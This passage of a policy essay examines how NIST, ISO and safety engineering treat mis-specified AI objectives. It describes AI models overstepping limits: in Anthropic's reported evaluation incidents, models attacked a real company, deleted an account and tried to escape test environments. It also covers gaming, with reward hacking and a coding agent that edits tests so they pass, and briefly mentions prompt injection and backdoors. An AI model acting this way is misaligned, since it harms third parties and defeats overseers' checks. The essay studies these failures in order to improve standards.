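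Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September the company had revised this view, concluding that the models had also pursued the task recklessly and shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue.

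A mis-specified objective explains part of this. The models' instructions were to find the flag, but no prompt specified which systems they could attack. This omission is of the same kind as leaving the laps out of the car's reward. Anthropic tested the effect of supplying the missing limit by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder of the scope, but it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message. For Opus 4.7, a note from the operator prohibiting access ended all contact with the real company, while evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

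But the effect wore off quickly. When the reminder came three turns earlier, Mythos 5 stopped in only 40% of reruns. A complete instruction would have helped, but its effect might not have lasted through a session of many hours.

Other results are hard to blame on the wording of the task. When shown its own evidence one piece at a time, Mythos 5 judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident it clearly said so about 1% of the time. When it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, stronger signs of a real network made it far more likely to say that the target might be real, but it carried on about as often as before. It gave up the plan only when it was told outright in a message that the host was on the public internet. A person with the same incomplete instructions would probably have stopped to ask at some point after failing to buy a phone number and before uploading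 malware.

The attacks also differ from the circling car in that they gained nothing under the objective as written. The flags were on simulated machines, so breaking into an unrelated company could not earn one. The models therefore weren't gaming the task in the usual sense. The objective was at fault because it did not penalize the harm they did.

The objective used in training may have mattered more than the prompt. Anthropic found flawed training tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable and the model tried workarounds such as guessing passwords, sometimes reasoning that the setting was only a simulation. The company suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to escape their test environments more than others do. In a simplified simulation of a separate attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to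 reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did.

In Mythos 5, biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% late. This is evidence against the simple explanation that training rewarded such reasoning, since it should then have become more common. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Its most useful evidence comes from tasks that Anthropic left out of the final Mythos 5's training. These tasks were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and employees found the resulting version more usable. When it later trained a version with more of these tasks, the median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale where 10 is worst. Anthropic now considers the omission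 a mistake. It looks a lot like mis-specification, since the training rewarded finishing tasks and did too little to teach the model when to stop. But Anthropic wanted both a cautious model and a convenient one and chose between them, so its intent wasn't entirely settled.

Asking Rudner and Toner's two questions might have revealed the missing scope with very little effort. "What could go wrong if a capable hacker will do anything to find this flag?" has a fairly obvious answer. But the team believed the network was sealed, so it could reasonably have decided that scope didn't matter. Checking the objective would not have revealed the misconfiguration, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

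The incidents do support the argument's claims about scores and about trial and error. A record of flags captured would have shown only some failed attempts. Anthropic found the first three incidents only by searching about 141,000 transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and it found the fourth, which dated from January, in August. The harm happened during the tests that developers run to find problems before release. The evidence is still mostly Anthropic's account of its own models, though the company has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for an outside investigation.

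### Whether validity and safety already cover it

NIST's list of characteristics already includes validity and safety, which cover systems that don't suit their intended use or that hurt someone, so a drafter could fairly ask what a mis-specified objective adds. Barrett and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they put the whole subject under safety. MITRE seems to as well, because it was willing to settle for a longer accuracy section. CSET (2022) didn't repeat its request for a new characteristic when it commented on NIST's first draft, and concentrated on matters such as clearer terms and better documentation.

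But a developer can satisfy both headings without looking at the objective. A description of the intended use can omit the laps, just as the reward function did, and safety covers only cases that cause harm, so it would not cover a car circling an empty track.

This objection succeeds against adding a separate characteristic, but not against the more modest request that the framework mention the problem somewhere. NIST could instruct developers, in two or three sentences under validity, to compare the objective with its purpose and write down the differences. This would achieve nearly as much as a new heading and be easier for NIST to accept.

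### A cause rather than a harm

Safety engineers have precise terms for the steps that lead to an accident. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition that can result in harm, from a risk, which also accounts for the harm's likelihood and severity. Khlaaf also separates errors, such as a human action that produces an incorrect result, from the faults they leave in software and the failures that may follow. If a designer leaves laps out of a racing car's reward function and the car never finishes a race, the omission is the error, the reward function contains the fault, and not finishing is the failure.

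None of these is a risk until someone connects it to a consequence. The severity of mis-specification depends on whether the system drives a toy car or allocates hospital beds. Listing it beside discrimination and privacy would also lead people to count some problems twice. The Amazon tool, for example, would appear under both bias and mis-specification. MITRE evidently saw the difficulty, because in the same submission it asked NIST to clarify the distinction between risks and characteristics.

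Yet Khlaaf's account of software also gives a good reason to name causes. Mechanical parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how often they break, but software failures are systematic. Khlaaf cites the car-safety standard ISO 26262, under which a systematic failure has a definite cause that people can remove only by changing the design, the documentation or something else relevant. Every car trained on "don't crash" is liable to end up driving in circles. A failure rate from past accidents will not help an engineer fix this, because the engineer needs to know about the reward function.

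The sensible response is to describe mis-specification as a source of risk and require assessors to pair it with a harm. A company's risk register can do this with one column for causes and another for consequences. MIRI's category would need more work to fit such a register, because it mixes a cause (mis-specified goals), a behaviour (deception), a capability (long-term planning) and a human decision (deploying agents without safeguards).

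### Alignment and the vocabulary of safety

Khlaaf also objects to the word "alignment" itself. A system requirement states what a system should do to meet its stakeholders' needs. Khlaaf treats following human values as one more requirement, and a subjective one. Safety is a separate matter of preventing harm to people, property or the environment, and a system can meet all its requirements and still cause harm. Khlaaf argues that by confusing the two, the AI community has let developers "abdicate safety", because they can present a system that does what they intended as though it were safe.

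This objection is largely right, but it applies to some of the proposals more than others. GovAI's principle refers to "human values and intentions", and MIRI's definition adds "expectations". These three can conflict, and no tester could check a system against all of them. The objection applies less to MITRE's text, which compares a metric with a description of expected behaviour, both of which a person can examine, although "Goal Alignment" in the title reintroduces some of the vagueness. If Khlaaf is right, Barrett and colleagues also chose the wrong heading, and the check belongs with requirements and validation.

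Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to behave properly. For Anthropic's tests, this definition would probably have listed the machines in scope and required a closed network. That would have dealt with the missing limit without using the word "alignment". But a description of the racing car's operating conditions (a dry track, daylight, no other vehicles) could be complete and correct while the car went round in circles, so developers would still need to examine the objective.

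A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. MIRI wanted NIST to require one for some powerful systems. More recently, safety engineers have criticized how researchers write safety cases for advanced AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that these researchers concentrate too much on the moment of deployment and argue, in effect, that a model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, with testing as one step among many.

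Feakins and colleagues accept that alignment problems can be analysed. Their case study treats deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, as a hazardous event like any other. Their criticism gives some support to a check on objectives, provided that developers carry it out before training and keep the record. Testing only the finished model would repeat the mistake they describe.

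### Whose intent counts

A system that matches its designers' intent can still cause harm if the intent is bad, and Khlaaf holds that safety has to cover this harm too. Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz make a related point in their work on "hard choices" in AI. People disagree about what safe or ethical behaviour would be in a given setting, and developers cannot settle that disagreement with better mathematics, so they need to deliberate with the people the system will affect.

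For a recommender system, the standard example of mis-specification, Rudner and Toner say that the ideal specification would "presumably" be to maximise engagement without radicalising some users. This is a charitable guess about what the platforms wanted. If a company wanted engagement and didn't much care how it got it, its system had the right objective by the company's own standards, and a check against designer intent would find nothing wrong.

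The submissions to NIST also disagree on whose intent they mean. CSET refers to the operator, Barrett and colleagues to the designer, and GovAI and MIRI to humans in general. The Future of Life Institute came closest to addressing the problem when it separately proposed that NIST adopt "loyalty" as a principle. An AI system is loyal to a person to the extent that it serves that person's goals. The institute wanted developers to disclose conflicts of interest between a system's users and its creators. An AI financial adviser that steers customers towards its owner's products might do exactly what its designer intended and still be disloyal to those customers.

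A check for mis-specification cannot replace an assessment of harm, and a standard that includes such a check should say so. Otherwise a company could cite a well-specified objective as evidence that its product is good for people. The check has some value even where intent is contested, because it requires the company to write down what it wanted. Regulators, customers and critics can challenge a written purpose much more easily than one known only to the product team, or one the company can revise afterwards by saying it never intended a bad result.

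### The cost to makers of simple systems

Most organisations that use AI are not training advanced agents. Rudner and Toner wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of machine learning systems performed narrow, well-defined tasks such as detecting credit card fraud, and that specification problems in simple applications were unlikely to cause major harm because people would often catch them quickly. Extra paperwork for all these systems would be expensive and prevent very little harm. CSET raised a similar worry about the framework as a whole in its 2022 comments, noting that mapping risks could take a lot of resources, that small and medium-sized organisations face different challenges from large ones, and that NIST might specify a minimum version.

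Several proposers would limit the burden to powerful systems. MIRI aimed its proposed actions mainly at systems that could harm society on a large scale. Barrett and colleagues suggest that guidance on objectives could focus on the most advanced general-purpose AI, so the burden would fall only on a small number of upstream developers, the companies whose models others build on.

That would leave out some of the best-known cases. Amazon's hiring tool did one narrow task, and so does a recommender system. They were worrying because of their influence over people's lives and, for the recommenders, the number of people they reached. Neither influence nor reach depends on how advanced the technology is. A threshold based on consequences would cover both systems and still exempt the racing car.

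Limiting the check to upstream developers would also miss objectives that other people write. In the Anthropic incidents, part of the fault was in the prompt for one exercise. Any business that gives an AI agent a task now writes objectives of this kind, often in a few lines and without thinking of it as engineering. Asking what the agent might do to finish the job, and stating what it must leave alone, takes a few minutes. That is worth the time when the agent has access to customer records or a company's bank account, though requiring a formal analysis of each prompt would be absurd.

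## What NIST has written about mis-specified objectives

Everyone who wrote to NIST about mis-specified objectives wanted its guidance to mention them in some form. NIST has never given the problem its own entry. The AI RMF covers parts of it under validation. NIST has come closer to naming it in a 2024 draft profile, from which it later cut the phrase, and in a 2026 request for information on the security of AI agents.

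### Warnings before the framework

The clearest official description of the problem is older than the framework. It appears in a technical appendix to *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to federal agencies on regulating private-sector AI. OMB warned that when people hand decisions to an AI system, it may pursue the goals they set in ways that depart from the "original human intent", with harmful side effects on privacy, civil rights or safety, for example. This wording describes a cause of harm and applies to both hiring tools and advanced agents.

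OMB compared the problem with delegating to people, which carries some of the same risks, and concluded that existing approaches to risk remain relevant even if AI puts new demands on them. The comparison is a good one. A manager who pays sales staff for each contract they sign may get contracts that customers soon cancel, and can respond by sampling contracts and limiting what staff may promise. But a salesperson usually knows that the company wants customers who stay, while a simple system like the racing car has no such background knowledge.

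The memo gave agencies very little to do about this risk, and companies with badly chosen reward functions had no particular reason to read it. Agencies regulating an AI application were to state its "intended optimizations or outcomes" where relevant. OMB also suggested that the consequences of a tool failing, "or for that matter" succeeding, could help to determine how much regulation it needs, which applies to the circling car. But the memo's main purpose was to restrain regulators. OMB told them to avoid a precautionary approach and to consider whether they needed new rules.

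A year later, NIST raised a related concern with developers themselves in its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). The overview says that work on potentially catastrophic scenarios should consider "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". The wording almost certainly came from the Future of Life Institute, whose comments to NIST contain a nearly identical sentence. NIST left out the institute's references to existential risk and to "general" AI systems, and its call to act "proactively".

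This is good evidence that an outside comment can get into a NIST document quickly and almost word for word. The success was modest, though, because NIST didn't define alignment, and none of the example categories it proposed for the framework's four functions covered it. The sentence also tied alignment to advanced systems and catastrophic risks, so it gave the makers of a hiring tool no reason to examine the tool's objective.

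### Intended purposes in version 1.0

NIST removed the sentence on alignment from version 1.0 of the framework, published in January 2023. In that version, NIST advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks, but it doesn't mention the alignment of advanced systems, mis-specified objectives or specification gaming.

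One appendix lists 14 risks that are new or greater in AI than in traditional software. Several concern training data, but none concerns the objective. The closest is the difficulty of predicting or detecting side effects, which could result from a bad objective but also have many other causes. NIST's definition of an AI system may not help, because it treats the system's objectives as given, and an assessor who starts from it has no particular reason to question them.

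Another appendix comes closer to describing mis-specified objectives. In discussing how people work with AI, NIST warns that turning complex human behaviour into measurable quantities can remove necessary context, which is a fair description of how a proxy goes wrong. NIST is concerned that the missing context makes it harder to understand a system's effects on people, but it doesn't discuss what happens when a system is trained to increase the measured quantity.

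NIST also dropped the description of accuracy that MITRE had criticised in the first draft. In version 1.0, NIST says that measures of accuracy should demonstrate external validity, meaning that the results hold beyond the training conditions. Testing for this would expose a racing car that had memorised a single track, but not the circling car, which avoids collisions on every track.

The main practical content of the framework is in its subcategories, which are short statements of what an organisation should have done. Several of them bear on objectives, and a careful team that followed them would probably notice that the car never completes a lap. A team that took a narrower view of its job could follow the same ones and miss the problem:

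| Subcategory | Team that finds the fault | Team that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1: document the intended purpose | Writes "race round the track quickly and safely" | Writes "drive safely on a closed track" |
| Map 1.6: elicit the system's requirements | Asks the drivers, who mention laps | Asks the safety manager, who mentions collisions |
| Measure 1.2: assess whether the metrics are appropriate | Adds lap times | Confirms that the sensors count collisions correctly |
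| Measure 2.5: demonstrate that the system is valid | Finds that the car completes no laps | Finds no collisions in 100 hours |
| Manage 1.1: decide whether the system achieves its purposes and objectives | Decides that it doesn't | Decides that it does |

The second team followed every step, but the purpose it wrote in the first row mistakenly left out the laps. Every later check compared the car with that purpose.

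Manage 1.1 comes closest in the framework to a direct check, because it mentions a system's "intended purposes and stated objectives" together. The circling car achieves its stated objective but not its intended purpose. NIST neither tells organisations to look for such a difference nor says what to do if they find one. It is also unclear whether "stated objectives" means the reward function or what the organisation hopes to gain from the system. NIST's *Manage*, the web page with advice on this subcategory, starts with whether AI is the right solution to a business problem, and with weighing a system's risks against its benefits.

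The framework's best protection against the second team's mistake is probably Measure 1.3, which calls for experts who didn't build the system, or independent assessors, to take part in regular assessments. A racing driver would notice the missing laps within minutes, but NIST recommends consulting users and specialists in the field only "as necessary", depending on how much risk the organisation will accept. The framework also lets organisations choose which subcategories to follow.

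NIST uses the word "alignment" in the first of its roadmap's ten priorities, but there it means keeping the framework consistent with international standards. The second priority, better methods for testing and evaluation, is broad enough to include work on objectives if NIST chose to do it.

### Proxies in the Playbook

NIST's most useful text on the subject is in the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each subcategory of the framework. The Playbook's *Measure* section describes the use of proxies as a validation risk. Development teams often construct proxies for things they can't observe directly, and NIST's examples include fairness, honesty and "hireability". NIST recommends that teams show that an indicator measures the concept it is meant to measure, which is called construct validity, and that they document the assumptions behind the indicator.

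This advice fits Amazon's case well. To demonstrate construct validity, the engineers would have needed independent evidence of which applicants were strong, such as later performance reviews, and would have had to check whether the tool's ratings agreed with it. They might also have asked why membership in a women's chess club should count against an applicant. The reviews could also have been biased, but the engineers would at least have had to state that they were treating past hiring decisions as correct.

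Other parts of the Playbook support the same kind of check. NIST suggests that organisations record their criteria for selecting metrics, the metrics they considered but didn't use, and their justification for the ones they chose. An auditor could learn a lot from a record that a platform had considered user satisfaction and chosen watch time instead. NIST's advice on data selection, as reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, includes documenting how a team identified "constructs and proxy targets". A proxy target is what a model learns to predict in place of what people care about, so this advice does apply to the objective used in training. In *Map*, NIST also states that "highly accurate and optimized systems can cause harm", which is close to what MITRE wanted it to recognise.

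But construct validity is a concept from measurement, and a good measure can still be a bad objective. Suppose the racing team studies 200 human drivers and finds that instructors rate those with fewer collisions as more careful. Collisions would then pass a reasonable test of construct validity as a measure of careful driving. Yet every driver in the study was trying to complete the lap, so none of them avoided collisions by driving in circles. Training a car to minimise collisions rewards this behaviour, and the relationship the team found no longer holds.

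A team can partly deal with this by repeating the test on the trained system, and NIST recommends reassessing metrics regularly. But in its advice on validity, NIST lists confounding variables, spurious correlations and the spread of errors as problems that poor validation may leave undetected, and doesn't mention that training a system to raise a proxy can make the proxy worse. NIST could extend its sound advice on measurement to cover objectives by adding a sentence on this.

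Such an addition to the Playbook used to be fairly easy to make. When NIST published AI RMF 1.0, it said that people could email comments on the Playbook at any time and that it would review and integrate them twice a year. NIST now says on its website that it will update the Playbook after it revises the AI RMF, so a suggestion made today may have to wait until that revision is finished.

### A phrase that NIST cut

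NIST's April 2024 draft profile for generative AI included the phrase "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under Human-AI Configuration, but the final profile, published in July 2024, omits it. In the final version, that category covers people's interactions with generative AI, in which they may treat a system as if it were human, distrust it without good reason, rely on it too much or become emotionally attached to it. The profile has 12 risk categories and does not include the separate Misalignment category that MIRI requested.

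NIST probably removed the phrase about mis-specification because it didn't fit the category. As MIRI had pointed out, a bad reward function is not an interaction between a person and a system, and the category is more coherent without it. NIST in effect accepted half of MIRI's criticism, since it removed the phrase but didn't create a new category for it. It is less likely that NIST left out mis-specification because older systems have it too. NIST describes the profile as covering risks that are new with generative AI or made worse by it, and the profile includes privacy problems, which are much older than generative AI. Generative AI has also made mis-specification worse, for example through training on people's approval, which can reward a model for being persuasive instead of correct.

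The omission affects what a developer is likely to do. Suppose a company finds that its language model gives wrong answers in a confident tone. In the profile, it would find this problem under "confabulation", NIST's name for confidently presented false content. The company might add a fact-checking step or give the model access to better sources, and both would probably help. But if the model sounds confident because raters preferred confident answers, the company also needs to examine how it collects and uses ratings. A category for mis-specified goals would have been an obvious reminder to do that.

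### Specification gaming as a security risk

The subject came back in January 2026, this time as a matter of security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents, which it described as systems that combine a generative model with software tools and can act on their own. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates three kinds of risk that come from the models inside agents:

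- attacks through data, such as hidden instructions on a web page that an agent reads, or corrupted training data
- backdoors that somebody has deliberately placed in a model
- harmful behaviour by models that nobody has compromised, for example "models that exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives"

NIST's 2026 request reflects a change in how it thinks about security. The AI RMF had described secure systems as those that maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing "unauthorized access and use". Its examples of common concerns were adversarial examples, poisoned data and the theft of models or data, all of which normally involve an attacker. In the 2026 request, NIST still wants to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, but accepts that the system itself can threaten them while carrying out its task. Oddly, the request refers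 readers to the AI RMF's section on "secure and resilient" AI and the related security assessments, but not to its material on validation, which contains NIST's advice on checking whether a system does what people intended.

The phrase "or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives" also groups specification gaming with goal misgeneralisation. The difference hardly matters to someone protecting a database, since the records are lost either way. But the person fixing the system needs to know which problem it has, because a better reward function will help only if the original one was faulty.

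NIST's questions cover threats, protective measures, assessment, limits on where agents can operate, and what government could do. None is specifically about how developers choose or check an agent's objective. The measures NIST mentions are mostly ways to contain or supervise an agent, such as giving it only the access it needs, monitoring it continuously, requiring human approval for consequential actions, and finding ways to undo what it has done. NIST also mentions prompt engineering, which could include stating the task better, but as one security control among many.

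The request closed to comments in March. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published that May as NIST AI 800-5, reports wide agreement that agents present new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Commenters also largely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. These headline findings don't separate specification gaming from attacks by outsiders, so they are not evidence that security specialists have accepted specification gaming as part of their field.

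Federal documents have since begun calling AI "super intelligence" (SI), after the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on its task, or the operator's arrangements for human oversight.

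### What the security approach catches and misses

Treating mis-specification as a security threat makes it considerably easier to assess and manage. An assessor can show that an agent has broken into a database by comparing a log of its actions with the access rules, and organisations already keep both. Showing that a system has failed validation requires a good account of what the system was for, which may be incomplete or disputed. Organisations also have security staff, budgets and procedures for reporting incidents, but few have anyone whose job is to question a reward function.

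This approach handles cases like the incidents at Anthropic well. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user records, which is a breach of confidentiality, and deleted at least one account, which is a breach of integrity. An assessor could record both without first deciding how far to blame the prompt, the training or the model's reasoning. Anthropic's own view of how far each was to blame changed between July and September.

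It would also cover less dramatic failures. Suppose a hospital wants to save money without interrupting its work, but tells an agent only to reduce its cloud computing bill. The agent shuts down a server that looks idle at night but runs the morning's appointment system. Patients can't get their appointments, so this is a loss of availability, and a security team would investigate it even if nobody on the team had heard of specification gaming.

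A more typical case of specification gaming is harder to classify. A programmer tells a coding agent to make every test pass, and the agent edits the tests instead of fixing the program. If the agent had permission to edit those files, whether it threatened integrity depends on whether that term covers bad changes by an authorised party as well as changes by an unauthorised one. The request for information doesn't settle this. A company could therefore reasonably decide that its agent had no security problem, even if the software it released didn't work.

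The recommender system is clearly not covered. It reads viewing histories that it has permission to read, and ranks videos already on the platform for people who have opened the app. If it steers some of them towards extremist material because that keeps them watching, it has not leaked or altered any data, the service is running normally, and no control has failed. The request for information would exclude most such systems anyway, because it covers only agents that use a generative model and can make lasting changes outside themselves.

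The hiring tool is out of scope for the same reasons. NIST also excluded chatbots that don't act autonomously, unless they affect the security of agents. The request therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that has learned to tell people what they want to hear, although this is now one of the most common ways the public encounters a flawed objective. Over the four years from the concept paper to the request, NIST described the failure more specifically but covered fewer of the systems that have it.

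The usual security remedies would not help much in these cases. Restricting an agent to the access it needs works when the harm comes from access it didn't need. But a recommender can do harm using only the viewing histories and video catalogue it needs. Similarly, a coding agent that can't edit the tests may instead write a program that recognises them and returns the expected answers, because its objective still rewards passing them.

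The security approach is still justified, because an agent with access to bank accounts needs firm limits however well its developers have specified its objective, and a bad objective is only one reason it might exceed them. But an organisation may take a clean security record as evidence that its AI systems' objectives are sound. NIST's current draft on attacks against machine learning does nothing to prevent this, since it leaves out threats that have no attacker. For makers of recommender systems and hiring tools, the Playbook's few paragraphs on proxies are still the most relevant thing NIST has written.

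## How safety engineering, ISO, the European Union and China treat the same risk

A security team looks for broken controls, so it will usually approve a machine that works normally but still does harm. Safety engineers routinely deal with such machines, and for decades they have counted wrong specifications among the causes of accidents. Some of their methods also apply to AI, but the international AI standards reflect this work less than one might expect.

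### Accidents that began in the specification

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, studied 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed. Its booklet for people who design, install and use such systems, *Out of control* (2003), describes 12 of the incidents in detail and summarises the other 22. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them (15 incidents), according to a trade news item, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Changes after commissioning caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

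The 44% describes the 34 incidents HSE studied and can't serve as a failure rate for industry, though people often quote it that way. HSE wanted to raise awareness through case studies and didn't draw a random sample. With so few incidents, reclassifying one moves a share by about three percentage points. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, although HSE maintains that its findings and lessons still apply. The study supports the more modest claim that competent engineers in established industries often wrote requirements with something important missing and learned of the omission from an accident.

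A chemical tank's controller might be specified to close the inlet valve when the level gauge reads 90%, with no instruction for what to do if the gauge sticks at 60%. If the gauge does stick there, the valve stays open and the tank overflows, even though the controller has met its specification throughout, much as the circling car satisfies "don't crash".

The controller runs into the gap in its specification only when a gauge happens to stick, which may take years. A system trained to keep the gauge reading below 90% might learn to do so by interfering with the gauge. HSE's incidents are therefore good evidence that people leave gaps in specifications, but they are little help in predicting how quickly a learning system will find them.

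### Cars that are dangerous without being faulty

Carmakers already had a standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, which Khlaaf cites on systematic failures. It covers faults that make a vehicle do something other than what it is meant to do, and is based on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) does not rely on that assumption. It covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though their electronics have no such faults. The car industry calls this subject "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

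ISO 21448 divides the causes into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that does the same, such as a sensor with too short a range. Suppose a car using adaptive cruise control runs into the back of a lorry. If the designers never fully specified what distance the car should keep, the specification was insufficient (ISO uses almost exactly this example), and better radar would not fix it. If they specified a safe distance but the radar couldn't detect the lorry in heavy rain, the performance was insufficient.

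Either kind does nothing until a "triggering condition" activates it, such as rain or an uncommon road sign that the designers left out of the specification. This model fits learning systems less well. Rain occurs independently of a radar's weaknesses, but reinforcement learning in effect searches for behaviour that scores well, and it can find a gap that ordinary driving would hardly ever expose. An engineer who estimated the danger from how often the triggering condition occurs in traffic could greatly underestimate it.

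ISO 21448 defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", which seems to leave no gap between intent and specification, but a specification can still be insufficient if it leads to hazardous behaviour. Assessors therefore don't have to reconstruct what the designers had in mind, which avoids most of the argument over whose intent counts. However, a specification that is useless but safe passes. For example, a reward function that makes a car circle an empty track would not be an insufficiency, because the car endangers nobody, but one that makes a car avoid collisions by stopping suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway clearly would be.

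A reward function would probably count as part of the specification, although ISO's definitions don't mention rewards. The standard extends the term to requirements that engineers derive from the main specification, and to the specifications of individual electronic elements as well as of the whole vehicle. A reward function for a car's route planner defines what that element should achieve.

The manufacturer first specifies the function, identifies hazards, and looks for insufficiencies and the conditions that might trigger them. It changes the design where necessary, including the specification itself. It then tests the vehicle in scenarios it knows to be dangerous, and separately estimates the remaining risk from scenarios nobody has thought of. That estimate is valuable here because a designer who forgot something will also have left it off the list of known dangers. After release, the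 manufacturer keeps watching for incidents.

The target set for the tests can have gaps too. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour, which a car could pass without leaving the depot. ISO does say that a manufacturer may need more than one target, and a sensible manufacturer would add a minimum distance in real traffic.

The standard applies to production road vehicles that depend on complex sensors and algorithms. ISO explicitly assigns "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" in these vehicles to it. Hiring tools and video recommenders have no equivalent standard.

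### AI standards in which the objective belongs to the company

In February 2023, SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC 23894). It adapts ISO 31000 to AI and keeps that standard's definition of risk, which covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. A note warns that other standards use "risk" only for bad outcomes, and that the difference often causes confusion.

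Two annexes hold the lists that a company is most likely to copy into its risk register. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American member of ISO, sets out both:

- **Objectives:** safety, security, privacy, fairness, robustness, transparency and explainability, ease of maintenance, accountability, effects on the environment, specialist staff, and a sufficient supply of good data for training and testing.
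- **Risk sources:** complexity of environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, machine learning, system hardware, the system life cycle, and technology readiness.

ISO defines a "risk source" as something that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things. Mis-specification belongs in this category, but SC 42 didn't include the objective in it.

In its entry on machine learning, ISO/IEC 23894 states that a system's behaviour depends critically on its algorithms and training data. The entry also covers poor or unrepresentative data, data tampering, and systems that keep learning after release, but not what the system is trained to achieve. An assessor using it on Amazon's hiring tool would at least consider data quality and might notice whose CVs the engineers had used. The entry does not help with the circling car, because the car generates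 its own experience and that experience is accurate.

The annex's closest match is the risk, listed under the life cycle, that a flawed design process may fail to anticipate the contexts in which people will use a system. But the circling car fails in the context its designers planned for. The annexes are also informative, so a company can use the guidance without working through them.

ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 42001, has more force because auditors can certify a company against its requirements. It covers how the company runs its AI work and sets no performance level for any particular system. It defines an objective as a "result to be achieved", and AI objectives are results the organisation sets for itself. Its annex of possible objectives and risk sources repeats the two lists from ISO/IEC 23894.

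Several of its controls would nonetheless help someone looking for a bad objective. A company should document why it is developing a system and what the system's goals are, and revisit the requirements if the system can't operate as intended. It should also define how it will verify and validate the system, and reconsider the intended use, among other things, if the system doesn't meet the criteria. For the circling car, whether these controls reveal the bad objective depends on what somebody wrote under "goals", a weakness NIST's framework shares.

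ISO/IEC 42001 is a little stronger on metrics. A company should identify all the relevant metrics for each performance criterion and how they affect one another. It can choose a metric by considering the consequences of different errors. The standard's example is the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. In a cancer screening tool, where a missed tumour is much worse than a false alarm, this reasoning should lead a team away from F1, because the score gives both errors similar weight. The team would then have checked a metric against its purpose, as MITRE wanted. But the standard places this advice under operation and monitoring, after training, and applies it to how people judge performance, so a company could train a system on a poor objective and choose excellent metrics afterwards.

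A company could also use the standard to commit itself voluntarily. ISO/IEC gives the example of an organisation that adopts fairness as an objective and must then carry it through requirements, data, training and validation. An organisation could likewise adopt "every system's training objective matches its documented purpose", which would give an auditor something definite to check. Few companies are likely to do so unprompted, since neither list suggests it.

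### Reward hacking in a report on functional safety

SC 42 does name the problem in another document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is for engineers who want to use AI in equipment that protects people, such as the system that stops a machine when someone gets too close. A short passage headed "Reward hacking algorithms" describes an AI system that finds a way to "game" its reward function. The resulting solution is mathematically better, but dangerous if it breaks assumptions that hold in the real setting.

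The report's example is a camera that sweeps an area and earns reward for detecting people. It learns to follow people around and may miss critical events elsewhere. Suppose the camera can watch four yards, one at a time, and earns one point for each second a person is in view. A guard sits in one yard all day, and the others are nearly always empty. Sweeping evenly earns about 900 points an hour, while watching only the guard earns 3,600. The camera detects people perfectly in both cases, but after training it will probably never look at the other three yards.

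ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers two countermeasures. The first is an independent system that checks the reward claimed by the main system and learns to counter the ways it games the reward. This would catch a camera that reported people who weren't there, but not the camera that stays pointed at the guard, because its reports are accurate. To catch that one, the checker would also have to measure something different, such as how long each yard has gone unwatched. The second countermeasure is to train a separate reward function in advance, based only on the desired outcome. This helps if designers can state that outcome completely, but they may wrongly believe they have, as the people who wrote the faulty reward did.

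The report's explanation of why engineers find these faults hard to catch is more useful than either remedy. In conventional safety work, engineers write a list of requirements and trace each behaviour back to one of them. In machine learning, the choice of training data and the loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) replace that list. There is no written requirement that the camera must watch every yard, so engineers have nothing to trace that behaviour back to. ISO/IEC also recognises that AI projects may start from vague goals, and that this makes it harder even to define a tolerable level of safety, since what counts as a safety function depends on the specification.

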